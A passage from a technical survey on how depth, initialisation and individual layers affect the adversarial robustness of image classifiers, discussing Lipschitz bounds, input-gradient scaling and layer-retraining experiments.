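Szegedy and colleagues avoided this matrix by using the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into spatial frequencies. A convolution does not mix these frequencies if the grid wraps around at its edges, so the example layer splits into 1,024 separate 64×64 matrices, one per frequency. The layer's gain is the largest singular value among them.

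*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) used the power method instead. The method starts with a random perturbation, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result, and repeats. The most amplified direction soon dominates. For example, if the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, each round multiplies the corresponding parts of the perturbation by 9 and 4, and after ten rounds the first part has grown about 3,300 times as much as the second. Standard deep-learning software can carry out each round without building W, because WᵀWx is the gradient of ½‖Wx‖².

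The other common operations generally do not increase the product. Like ReLU, max-pooling over separate windows has a constant of 1, because the maximum of a window cannot change by more than the largest change to any value in it. If the windows overlap, the constant can exceed 1, because one value can be the maximum of several windows. Averaging over separate 2×2 windows at least halves the l2 norm of a perturbation. In a plain CNN without normalisation, a large product therefore comes mainly from the weights.

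### Bounds for random weights

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* turns the product into a formula involving depth and width. Huang and colleagues assume that the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σⱼ in layer j. Their Theorem 1 covers fully connected layers with mⱼ units and activation functions whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1:

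E[Lip(f)] ≤ ∏ⱼ (√mⱼ₋₁ + √mⱼ) σⱼ.

The term in brackets comes from a known result about random matrices. An a×b matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers has a largest singular value of at most √a + √b on average. Theorem 2 is the version for convolutions, where layer j has mⱼ channels, an input grid of sⱼ × sⱼ positions and filters of size kⱼ × kⱼ:

E[Lip(f)] ≤ ∏ⱼ (sⱼ√mⱼ₋₁ + (sⱼ − kⱼ + 1)√mⱼ) σⱼ.

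Both bounds grow exponentially with depth if each layer's factor is above 1. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper and wider networks are less robust.

The convolutional bound is much looser than the other. Its proof treats the entries of the large matrix as independent, although a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position. For the 64-channel layer described above, with a weight variance of 2/(9 × 64), the formula gives a factor of about 29. The Fourier method gives roughly 3, because at each frequency the layer acts like a random 64×64 matrix whose entries have variance 2/64. Doubling the side of the grid would roughly double the formula's factor but hardly change the actual gain.

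Even the tighter bound for fully connected layers can be far from what a typical signal experiences. Suppose every layer has m units and the weights have variance 2/m, a common choice for ReLU networks. The factor per layer is

2√m × √(2/m) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83,

which comes to 2.83¹⁰ = 32,768 over ten layers (using the unrounded factor). The width has cancelled out. Wider layers raise the bound only if the weights do not shrink to compensate, which may be one reason why width had no consistent effect in Kent's experiments.

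A typical signal, by contrast, keeps its size. For a fixed input x, each entry of Wx has variance (2/m)‖x‖², so the squared length of Wx is 2‖x‖² on average. ReLU then sets about half of the entries to zero, which brings the average back to ‖x‖². A small perturbation in a random direction also keeps its size on average, because it passes through the same active units as the signal. Kent made a similar calculation for weights of variance 1 and found typical growth of √(m/2) per layer. Reducing the variance to 2/m makes that factor 1. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) likewise finds that wide random networks preserve the size of a fixed vector to within a constant factor.

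The 32,768-fold gap has two sources. Each matrix stretches its most amplified direction twice as much as a typical one, which contributes a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The remaining factor of 32 arises because the bound does not include the reduction from ReLU.

This gap doesn't refute the bound, since an attacker looks for an unusual direction rather than a typical one. Researchers have had difficulty determining theoretically how much a network can amplify a perturbation in such a direction. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves these bounds for random ReLU networks. They agree up to a constant factor for shallow networks, but the gap between them grows exponentially with depth for deep ones.

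### Why the largest gains rarely combine

An attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation only at the input, and the layers determine it after that. The perturbation can grow by the full product of the layers' maximum amplification factors only if each layer maps the direction it amplifies most onto the direction the next layer amplifies most.

Two small linear layers show how much this matters. Layer A multiplies the first of two coordinates by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and layer B does the reverse. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, so the product bound for A followed by B is 2.25. But together they multiply each coordinate by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so every perturbation shrinks. Ten layers that alternate between A and B shrink it to 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24 of its original size, while the product bound is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. Ten copies of A have the same depth and layer constants, but they amplify a perturbation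 of the first coordinate by the full factor of 58 because every layer stretches that same coordinate.

ReLU complicates the alignment. For a given image, it acts as a set of gates that let some units through unchanged and set the others to zero. Near that image, the network behaves like the matrix product

W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with ones for open gates and zeros for closed ones. A different image can open different gates and so change which directions survive. Closing gates can turn the output of one layer towards the preferred direction of the next, but it also removes part of the perturbation.

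Scaman and Virmaux calculated the largest share of the gain that the gates can preserve. Let u be the direction in which the most amplified perturbation leaves one layer, and v the direction that the next layer amplifies most, both with length 1. If u and v are the same, open gates preserve the full gain. If they are independent random directions in a wide layer, the products uᵢvᵢ are positive for about half the units and negative for the rest. The best choice is then to open only the gates whose products share one sign, and the sum of those products approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. Each activation layer therefore reduces the gain by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the true limit is about π⁴ ≈ 97 times lower than the product of the layers' constants.

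This calculation assumes that each matrix amplifies one direction far more than all others. If a matrix amplifies several directions by nearly the same amount, a perturbation that isn't aligned with the most amplified one may still grow almost as much. Training also adjusts neighbouring layers together, so the directions they amplify most need not be independent.

The product bound does not account for the effect of the gates because it uses only ReLU's Lipschitz constant. As *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the same bound must hold for every activation function with a constant of 1, including functions whose slope can be −1, while ReLU's slope is never negative. An activation that can flip signs could make all the products uᵢvᵢ positive and preserve 2/π of the gain, twice as much as ReLU in the random case.

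### How loose the bound is in practice

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Researchers therefore bound it from above by the product of the layers' constants and from below by the largest gain they can find at any input.

With only two input values, however, a fine grid search comes close to the exact answer. Scaman and Virmaux trained fully connected networks of this kind, with 20 units per layer, to fit a smooth random function. They also trained CNNs on MNIST and searched for the inputs with the largest gain by simulated annealing, a form of random search. The "largest gain found" for the CNNs in the table is a lower bound, which Scaman and Virmaux think is probably too low.

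| Layers | Two inputs: product bound | Two inputs: grid search | MNIST CNN: product bound | MNIST CNN: largest gain found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 174 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 790 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 12,141 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 4,500,000 | 107.8 |

In the two-input networks, the product of the layers' constants grew almost 600-fold between 4 and 10 layers, but the largest gain on the grid grew only 2.6-fold. One likely reason is that all four networks learned the same function. Fitting that function well limits how steep the whole network can be near the data, but doesn't limit the product.

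The CNNs matter more for the question of depth because they are plain and have no normalisation. The added layers all have 64 channels and 3×3 filters, and they do not shrink the grid. With each added layer, the product rose by a factor of about 5.4 and the largest gain found rose by a factor of about 1.3. The largest gain at the dataset's own images rose more slowly still, from 12.6 to 38.3. These results suggest that amplification grows with depth in such networks, though the search may have missed inputs with much larger gains.

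Scaman and Virmaux developed SeqLip to tighten the upper bound by accounting for alignment between neighbouring layers. It looks for the gate settings that give each pair of layers the largest gain, and multiplies the results. This lowered the bound about fivefold for the ten-layer CNN, to 820,000, and from 36 million to 5.5 million for AlexNet. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, the new bound of 2,463 was still 144 times the value from the grid search. SeqLip still assumes that the worst cases of different pairs can combine, and it allows gate settings that may not occur for any input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their theory, which does not cover interactions between non-neighbouring layers.

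In larger networks, the product can become practically meaningless. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of training images. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

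The gap could also mean that the lower bound is far too low, so Khromov and Singh tested it in several ways. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms in ResNet18 and averaged them in pairs. The norms at these points were larger overall, but by less than a factor of two. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136, the product was 389, and a dense search of a million points found a maximum of 144. The lower bound also changed very little when they replaced the original CIFAR-10 images with adversarially perturbed ones. These tests don't cover every image, but they suggest that the actual maximum near the data is much closer to the lower bound than to the product.

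Khromov and Singh also measured the effect of depth, in fully connected ReLU networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units. They trained four networks per depth on MNIST1D, a small dataset whose inputs have 40 values each. Beyond two layers, the trained networks' measures followed approximate power laws. The fitted slopes imply the following changes when depth doubles:

| Measure | After training | Before training |
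|---|---|---|
| Product bound | × 10 | × 1.2 |
| Largest Jacobian norm on the data | × 4.1 | ÷ 5.7 |
| Average Jacobian norm on the data | × 2.3 | ÷ 7.2 |

In trained networks, actual sensitivity rose with depth, but more slowly than the product. In untrained networks, it fell with depth, even though the product rose slightly. Whether sensitivity rises or falls with depth before training depends on the scale of the initial weights, and in Kent's untrained CNNs it rose up to 32 layers. The fits cover only a few depths, in a range too narrow to reliably distinguish a power law from exponential growth.

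Kent's trained CNNs cover a wider range of depths, and their susceptibility ratio grew more slowly. It rose fivefold between 2 and 32 layers, or only 5 or 6% per added layer. The ratio is an average over images, while the Lipschitz constant is a maximum, so a few images could have much larger gains. Even so, the average growth is far below the 50% per layer in the simple example of the product bound.

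### From amplification to a wrong answer

A small product bound can prove that a network is robust, but a large one cannot prove that it is vulnerable. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most K in the l2 norm, a perturbation δ changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2 · K‖δ‖. A prediction with margin M is therefore safe from every perturbation smaller than

M / (√2 · K).

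With a margin of 10 and K = 58, this guarantees safety up to an l2 norm of about 0.12. With the ten-layer MNIST network's product of 4.5 million, the guarantee shrinks to about 0.0000016. The product cannot rule out that perturbations just above this size fool the network, but it does not show that they do. Szegedy and colleagues, who calculated the bounds for AlexNet's layers, likewise cautioned that large values do not show that adversarial perturbations exist.

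Even when added layers do amplify a perturbation, the network may not become more vulnerable, because the layers may enlarge the margin just as much. Khromov and Singh's depth experiment does not compare the Jacobian norms with the margins, so it does not show which grew faster. Part of the increase they measured could come from larger scores, since cross-entropy training rewards ever larger differences between the scores. In one of their networks, converting the scores to probabilities dramatically reduced the measured Lipschitz constant. In Kent's trained networks, the lower accuracy under attack suggests that the margins did not grow as much as the amplification.

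## How input gradients change with depth

The product of the layers' gains gives the worst-case size of the input gradient, which measured gradients rarely approach. In a wide ReLU network with random weights, whether the typical input gradient shrinks, stays the same or grows with each added layer depends on the scale of the weights. This alone is weak evidence about vulnerability, because the network's scores shrink or grow along with the gradients, and training then changes both.

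### From one layer to the next

With random weights of variance 2/m, a typical perturbation keeps its size from layer to layer, as calculated above. The same reasoning covers any variance β². Suppose a small perturbation t enters a layer of m units. A unit with weights w responds with w·t, whose square averages β²‖t‖², and its ReLU gate is open if the image's own signal h gives w·h > 0. Replacing w with −w reverses the gate and leaves (w·t)² unchanged, and w and −w are equally likely, so on average exactly half of the squared response survives. Adding up the m units gives

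E‖t′‖² = (mβ²/2) ‖t‖²,

where t′ is the perturbation that leaves the layer. This recursion is a step in the main proof of Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*. The factor mβ²/2 is the same for every direction of t, so each added layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by it.

He initialisation, named after Kaiming He, uses the variance 2/m. LeCun initialisation uses 1/m, which would preserve the signal if there were no ReLU.

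| Weight variance | Factor per layer, squared gradient | Gradient norm after ten added layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m (LeCun) | 0.5 | 32 times smaller |
| 2/m (He) | 1 | unchanged |
| 3/m | 1.5 | 7.6 times larger |
| 4/m | 2 | 32 times larger |

In a convolutional layer, the number of inputs to each unit replaces m. With 3×3 filters and 64 input channels, that number is 576.

In Khromov and Singh's untrained networks, gradients fell with depth, as the recursion predicts for weights smaller than those set by He initialisation. Kent's untrained CNNs became more sensitive with depth, but they contain batch normalisation, which the recursion leaves out.

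### Why depth drops out under He initialisation

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached the same result for a much wider class of networks by counting paths. A path runs from one input value to one class score through a single unit in each layer. The derivative of the score with respect to that input is a sum over all paths with open gates, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When the derivative is squared and averaged, the cross terms between paths vanish because the weights are uncorrelated and have mean zero. With He initialisation, each step of a path contributes a factor of 2/(number of inputs to the unit) for the weight and ½ for the gate.

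In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, each input has 100 × 100 = 10,000 paths to a given score. Each path contributes 1/(3,072 × 100 × 100) to the mean square of the score's gradient with respect to that input, so the total is 1/3,072. A third hidden layer of 100 units would give 100 times as many paths, each contributing a hundredth as much, so the total would stay the same. In general, the mean square is 1/d for d inputs, whatever the depth and width.

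Each entry of the gradient is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. The gradient's l2 norm does not depend on d, but its l1 norm, which matters to an l-infinity attacker, grows like √d. The result covers any sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU, with or without strides (filters that skip positions to shrink the grid), but not residual networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that larger images make networks more vulnerable and that the architecture hardly matters.

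They tested the first half of this conclusion on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a CNN with the same number of parameters at each size. As predicted, the l1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, increasing eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth and eventually removed it. But the networks had very similar structures at every image size, so this experiment does not show that depth is irrelevant after training.

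Average pooling is an exception even at initialisation. It gives each of the a values in its window a fixed weight of 1/a, much smaller than a typical random weight, so each such layer divides the gradient's norm by √a. Three layers of 2×2 average pooling would make the norm eight times smaller. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the grid: strides, max-pooling and average pooling. The networks with average pooling were more robust than the others, at very similar accuracy, but less robust than the theory implied. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training. The effect of pooling on robustness is another reason to keep it constant when comparing depths.

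Results about untrained networks may still be relevant to trained ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradients they had at initialisation.

### Fluctuations in deep, narrow networks

A constant mean can hide large differences between individual networks. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with weights of He's variance. The mean square of each entry Z of the Jacobian is again 1/d at any depth, but the mean fourth power grows exponentially:

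E[Z⁴] ≥ (2/d²) · exp( ½ Σⱼ 1/mⱼ ),

where mⱼ is the width of hidden layer j. An upper bound has the same form with larger constants. If all layers have width m, the sum is roughly L/m, so depth matters only relative to width. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022), Hanin describes this ratio as the network's effective depth. By that measure, 64 layers of width 256 are equivalent to 16 layers of width 64.

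The fluctuations arise because each step of the recursion multiplies ‖t‖² by a random factor. With Gaussian weights and He initialisation, this factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of 5/m, since the layer has only m random units. Over L layers the factors multiply, so their logarithms add and the product is approximately log-normal. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) establishes this for a broad class of random networks. The logarithm of the squared norm has a variance of about 5L/m and a mean of about −5L/(2m).

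In narrow networks, added depth makes the typical gradient smaller, while a few networks with very large gradients keep the mean square constant. With 30 layers of width 64, the median gradient norm is 0.56 times the root-mean-square value, and about two-thirds of networks lie within a factor of 2.2 of the median. At width 512, the median is 0.93 times the root-mean-square value, and about two-thirds of networks lie within a factor of 1.3 of the median.

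These fluctuations also slow training. Hanin reproduces an experiment on MNIST in which fully connected networks with a larger sum of 1/mⱼ took more epochs, or passes through the training data, to reach 20% accuracy. A deep, narrow network may therefore be undertrained when an experimenter compares it with a shallow one. Whether the fluctuations affect robustness after training is less clear. Kent's 32-layer CNNs had an L/m of 1 at 32 channels and 0.125 at 256, yet their susceptibility ratios after training differed by less than 10%. Those networks use batch normalisation, and Hanin's theorems do not cover convolutions, though Hanin expects similar behaviour in CNNs whose number of channels grows from layer to layer.

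### Three initialisations and one upper bound

Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis from untrained networks to trained ones and found that the effect of depth depends on the initialisation. They measure robustness by the average change in the scores under a random perturbation:

P(f, ε) = E ‖ ∇f(x)ᵀ(x − x̂) ‖₂,

where x̂ is a random point within l2 distance ε of the image x. The average covers images, perturbations and initial weights. They call P "perturbation stability", although a higher value means a less robust network.

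Their Theorem 1 concerns fully connected ReLU networks with L layers, width m, d inputs and o outputs. The weights have standard deviation β₁ in the first layer, β in the middle layers and β_L in the last. Up to a constant,

P(f, ε)/ε ≲ ( √(L³m²β₁²β_L²) · e^(−m/L³) + √(m·o·β₁²β_L²) ) · γ^(L−2),

with γ = β/√(2/m). The square of γ is the recursion's factor mβ²/2. The term with L³ comes from the change in the weights during training, and the term with o describes the network at initialisation.

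| Initialisation | γ | Bound on P/ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 0.71 | ( √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · 0.71^(L−2) |
| He | 1 | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
| NTK | 1 | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

NTK initialisation is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks. It uses variance 2/m in every layer except the last, which uses 1/o. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness exponentially under LeCun initialisation and harms it polynomially under the other two. This polynomial harm is much milder than the exponential harm implied by Huang and colleagues' product bound, which grows by a factor of 2√2 per layer when converted to the same measure.

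The conclusion for LeCun initialisation is better supported than the one for He initialisation. Under LeCun initialisation an upper bound on P falls with depth, so P must eventually become small, but the rising upper bound under He initialisation doesn't show whether P rises too. That rise comes entirely from the training term, since the mean squared gradient at initialisation is constant with depth. Ignoring constants and the common factor 1/√d, a ten-layer He network with ten outputs has an initialisation term of 3.2. Its training term is 237 at width 64, 368 at width 1,000 and 0.14 at width 10,000. The bound therefore hardly depends on depth in a sufficiently wide network.

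The proof needs such widths because it relies on a result about small weight changes that holds only if m is at least of the order of L³d. At that width, the factor e^(−m/L³) makes the training term negligible. The predicted harm from depth is therefore largest at smaller widths, where the proof is less secure.

### Tests at depths 2 to 10

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are better evidence than the bound that depth does harm under He initialisation. They trained fully connected networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 for 50 epochs, then measured P. P rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. NTK initialisation, which they tested at 2, 6 and 10 layers, gave curves similar to those for He initialisation except at two layers. As the networks became wider, P first rose and then fell, which the bound predicts.

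In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with He initialisation on CNNs of 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. The differences between depths were much larger than in the fully connected networks. They did not report results for CNNs with LeCun initialisation, so the CNN experiments test only the part of the claim that says depth is harmful.

He initialisation keeps the mean squared gradient constant with depth, so the rise in P must come from training, as must the rise in Khromov and Singh's trained networks. To explain why trained plain networks become more sensitive with depth, we therefore need to know how training changes the weights, which the theory of random weights doesn't describe.

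Theorem 1 assumes "lazy" training, in which the network fits its data while its weights stay close to their initial values. Zhu and colleagues checked this assumption only for two-layer networks. Training that moves the weights a long way can work about as well in practice. Their 110-layer residual network reached 92.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a standard initialisation and 92.14% from a much smaller one meant to prevent lazy training. They prove a theorem for non-lazy training only in two-layer networks, so it cannot be used to study the effect of depth.

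### When scores shrink with the gradients

Zhu and colleagues did not attack their networks, and P does not measure vulnerability directly. It averages over random directions, whereas an attacker chooses the best one. For a single score, the best direction has about √d times the effect of a random one, where d is the input dimension, as in the linear classifiers of Fawzi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 this is a factor of 55. P therefore greatly understates the danger, but it can still show the trend in the gradient because the ratio is the same at every depth.

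The missing margin is a more serious problem. LeCun weights are He weights divided by √2. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so without biases, dividing the weights of all L layers by √2 divides every score by 2^(L/2). A ten-layer LeCun network is a He network with scores and gradients 32 times smaller, so the same perturbations change both networks' predictions, and the exponential benefit of depth at initialisation is only a change of scale.

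The small scale could lead to a real difference after training, but the direction is hard to predict. A deep network with LeCun initialisation has to enlarge its scores to make confident predictions, and its gradients may grow just as much. Zhu and colleagues point out that such networks are hard to train because ReLU removes half of the signal's energy in every layer, and they describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of training. Without the margins, the evidence that depth is harmful under He initialisation is also weaker, since the deeper networks may have had larger margins.

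### Adversarial perturbations in random networks

For random networks the ratio of score to gradient has an exact answer. Let a network without biases have one output, f(x), whose sign decides between two classes. Near a given image the network is linear, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The estimated l2 distance to the decision boundary is therefore

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The size of the gradient has dropped out, and with it both the effect of initialisation and Hanin's fluctuations. A lemma of Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, implies that with Gaussian weights the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. The estimated distance is then about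 ‖x‖/√d at every depth.

On CIFAR-10 that is 1.8% of the image's norm. For ImageNet images at VGG's usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 input values, it is 0.26%. The trained networks described earlier needed perturbations of similar size: 2.3% for the CIFAR-10 network attacked with DeepFool and about 0.3% for VGG-16 and VGG-19. The agreement may be partly luck, because trained networks have biases, more than two classes and weights that are no longer random, but it fits the suggestion that gradients on new images resemble those at initialisation.

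The estimate is useful only if the gradient stays nearly constant on the way to the boundary. Researchers proved this for increasingly general networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that gradient descent finds perturbations of order ‖x‖/√d in random networks where each layer is narrower than the one before. Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough in two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues extended this result to any fixed depth, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. With high probability, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and the step's length relative to the image is at most a constant times 1/√d. The constant in their proof grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee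 weakens for deeper networks, though the true distance to the boundary need not grow.

Extreme depth does change the outcome. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide random network with at least d³ hidden layers is nearly constant: with probability at least 0.9, its output has the same sign for every input, so no perturbation can change the class. The reason is that each ReLU layer pulls different inputs together. If two signals enter a wide random layer at an angle θ, they leave at an angle θ′ given by

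cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer and 47° apart after four.

This robustness has no practical value, because d³ is about 29 billion layers for CIFAR-10 and the resulting network assigns every input to one class. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) shows more generally that a network that assigns a fixed share of inputs to each class must have adversarial examples at any depth. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the border of a region that covers a fixed share of the space. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between constant depth and d³ layers, the range relevant to most questions about real deep networks.

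### Gradients that differ between nearby images

A nearly constant network can still have large gradients relative to its scores, but only if they change direction over very short distances. Milder forms of this rapid variation appear at ordinary depths. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi (2017) reported, with evidence from both fully connected and convolutional networks, that the correlation between a plain network's gradients at different inputs decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise. This "shattering" can occur while the gradient's size stays constant, so it is separate from vanishing or exploding gradients. Skip connections greatly reduce it.

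This happens because two inputs can open different ReLU gates, so their gradients follow different paths. In a very wide network with He initialisation, a layer whose incoming signals are at an angle θ multiplies the correlation between the gradients by 1 − θ/π. Each layer also reduces the angle between the signals, which slows the decay. Starting from a right angle, the formula for θ′ gives a correlation of about 0.03 after ten layers, compared with 0.001 if the signals stayed at right angles. Hanin describes Balduzzi's calculations as heuristic, and the exponential rate may not hold for all inputs and depths.

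An adversarial perturbation moves the image much less than this. A perpendicular change of 1.8% of the image's norm rotates the image by about 1°. By the same calculation, the correlation between the gradients before and after the change is 0.94 with ten hidden layers, 0.76 with 50 and 0.59 with 100. The single-step estimate is therefore good in shallow random networks and slowly gets worse with depth. Narrow or trained networks may behave differently.

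Shattering can make a deep plain network look more robust than it is. If the gradient changes a short distance from the original image, FGSM's single step may miss a boundary that is no further away than in a shallow network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* argues that a random function becomes rougher with depth, so a single gradient step should be less likely to find the adversarial examples that exist. The paper presents this as a likely consequence and does not prove it. PGD should be less affected, but it can also fail if the gradient varies within one step's length. Comparisons that rely on FGSM alone, such as the one by Cazenavette and colleagues, may therefore understate the vulnerability of their deepest plain networks.

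## Which layers the vulnerability comes from

The gain of a whole network does not show which layers make it vulnerable to a perturbation. The early layers might pass on a small, harmless disturbance that later layers enlarge until the prediction changes. Or the early layers might mix the features of different classes so much that no later layer could recover the right answer. Each added layer could amplify the disturbance further in the first case, but the number of later layers would hardly matter in the second. The experiments give some support to both explanations, and the early layers matter more than their small share of the weights suggests.

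### Amplification from layer to layer

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, followed perturbed images through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At each layer l they compared the features of the perturbed image x′ with those of the clean image x:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁.

An E_l of 0.1 means that the features changed by 10% of their total size. Unlike Kent's susceptibility ratio, E_l is relative to the signal, so it also rises if the signal shrinks.

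They made these measurements to explain why a defence had failed. They had trained a second network to clean each image before classification, with a loss that penalised pixel differences from the clean original. Against perturbations of up to 16/255, this denoiser removed about 62% of the average pixel difference, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% it reached with no denoiser. A cruder denoiser that removed only 18% of the difference raised accuracy to 36.7%. The layer measurements, averaged over 30 images, suggest that the better denoiser failed because the remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was almost as large as the change caused by the adversarial image without denoising, and much larger than the change caused by Gaussian noise.

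Liao and colleagues then trained the denoiser to match the clean image's logits instead of its pixels. Accuracy rose to 69.2%, and the change at the top layer fell close to the level caused by Gaussian noise. Yet the denoised images differed more from the originals in pixel values than the adversarial images did. The direction of a disturbance evidently matters more than its size, as expected if layers amplify some directions far more than others.

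The 69.2% is weak evidence of security because the attacks took no account of the denoiser, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A version of the defence won a 2017 competition. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) later tested it in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* against five attacks from the same competition, which could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps. It classified only 0.04% of images correctly under all five attacks.

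The amplification doesn't depend on whether the defence works, but it doesn't prove that the late layers are at fault. Late layers have to enlarge differences between classes to classify anything. If an early layer has already made a cat's features resemble a lorry's, later layers will enlarge that change too.

### Retraining part of a network

A more direct test is to retrain only some of the layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each, splitting them where the spatial grid shrinks. They trained a whole network with either standard or adversarial training. Then they reset some modules to random weights and retrained them with the other method, keeping the rest frozen. If the vulnerability arose in the late layers, adversarially retraining only those layers should remove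 it.

Siddiqui and Breuel found that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a 200-step PGD attack, robust accuracy stopped improving once the first three modules had adversarial training. Retraining only the first two modules of an adversarially trained network with standard training destroyed its robustness. In a finer test on ResNet-18, the gains levelled off after seven layers, and the first layer brought the largest single gain. On ImageNet, where they tested only ResNet-50 at 4/255, the middle modules mattered as well. They conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness.

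The accuracies in a very similar experiment support a weaker claim. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) split a ResNet and a VGG network in two, moving the cut one layer at a time. One side of the cut received adversarial training and the other standard training. The table gives the ResNet's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, in per cent. "First" means that the adversarial part was kept frozen from the initial training, and "last" means that it was retrained around a frozen standard part. The ResNet reached 48.4% with adversarial training throughout.

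| Position of the cut | Early part adversarial, first | Early part adversarial, last | Late part adversarial, first | Late part adversarial, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 0.0 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 47.1 |
| After stage 1 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 43.1 |
| After stage 2 | 12.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| After stage 3 | 29.3 | 45.8 | 0.1 | training failed |
| After stage 4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 0.0 | training failed |

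The effect of standard training on the first convolution depends heavily on the order in which the layers are trained. Retraining only the first convolution with standard training cut robust accuracy from 48.4% to 13.9%, but the network reached 47.1% when the later layers could adapt to a first convolution trained this way. The drop to 13.9% therefore reflects a mismatch between the layers as well as a weakness in the first one.

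Cutting the network after stage 2 allows a fairer comparison because it leaves two stages on each side. Adversarial training of the early half gave 29.8% when it came last and 12.5% when it came first. Adversarial training of the late half gave 17.5% and 0.0%. The early half was ahead by about 12 points in both cases, though it has only about 6% of the weights in a standard ResNet of this size. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a network can lose capacity in its last stage without becoming less robust. Still, neither half alone came close to 48.4%, and Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that all layers contribute.

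VGG is the more relevant case for plain CNNs. Full adversarial training gave it a robust accuracy of 42.5%. When the first two of its 13 convolutions were frozen after standard training and the rest were trained adversarially, robust accuracy was still 33.5%. When the first four were frozen, training failed and accuracy was no better than chance. The early features may have been too easy to disturb for any later layers to use, but the optimisation itself may also have failed, since plain networks are harder to train. Robust early layers did not protect the later ones. When the first four convolutions kept their adversarial training and the rest were retrained in the standard way, robust accuracy was 12.7%. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (2023) accordingly guarantees the robustness of the later layers only if the dependency between them and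 the robust part is strong enough.

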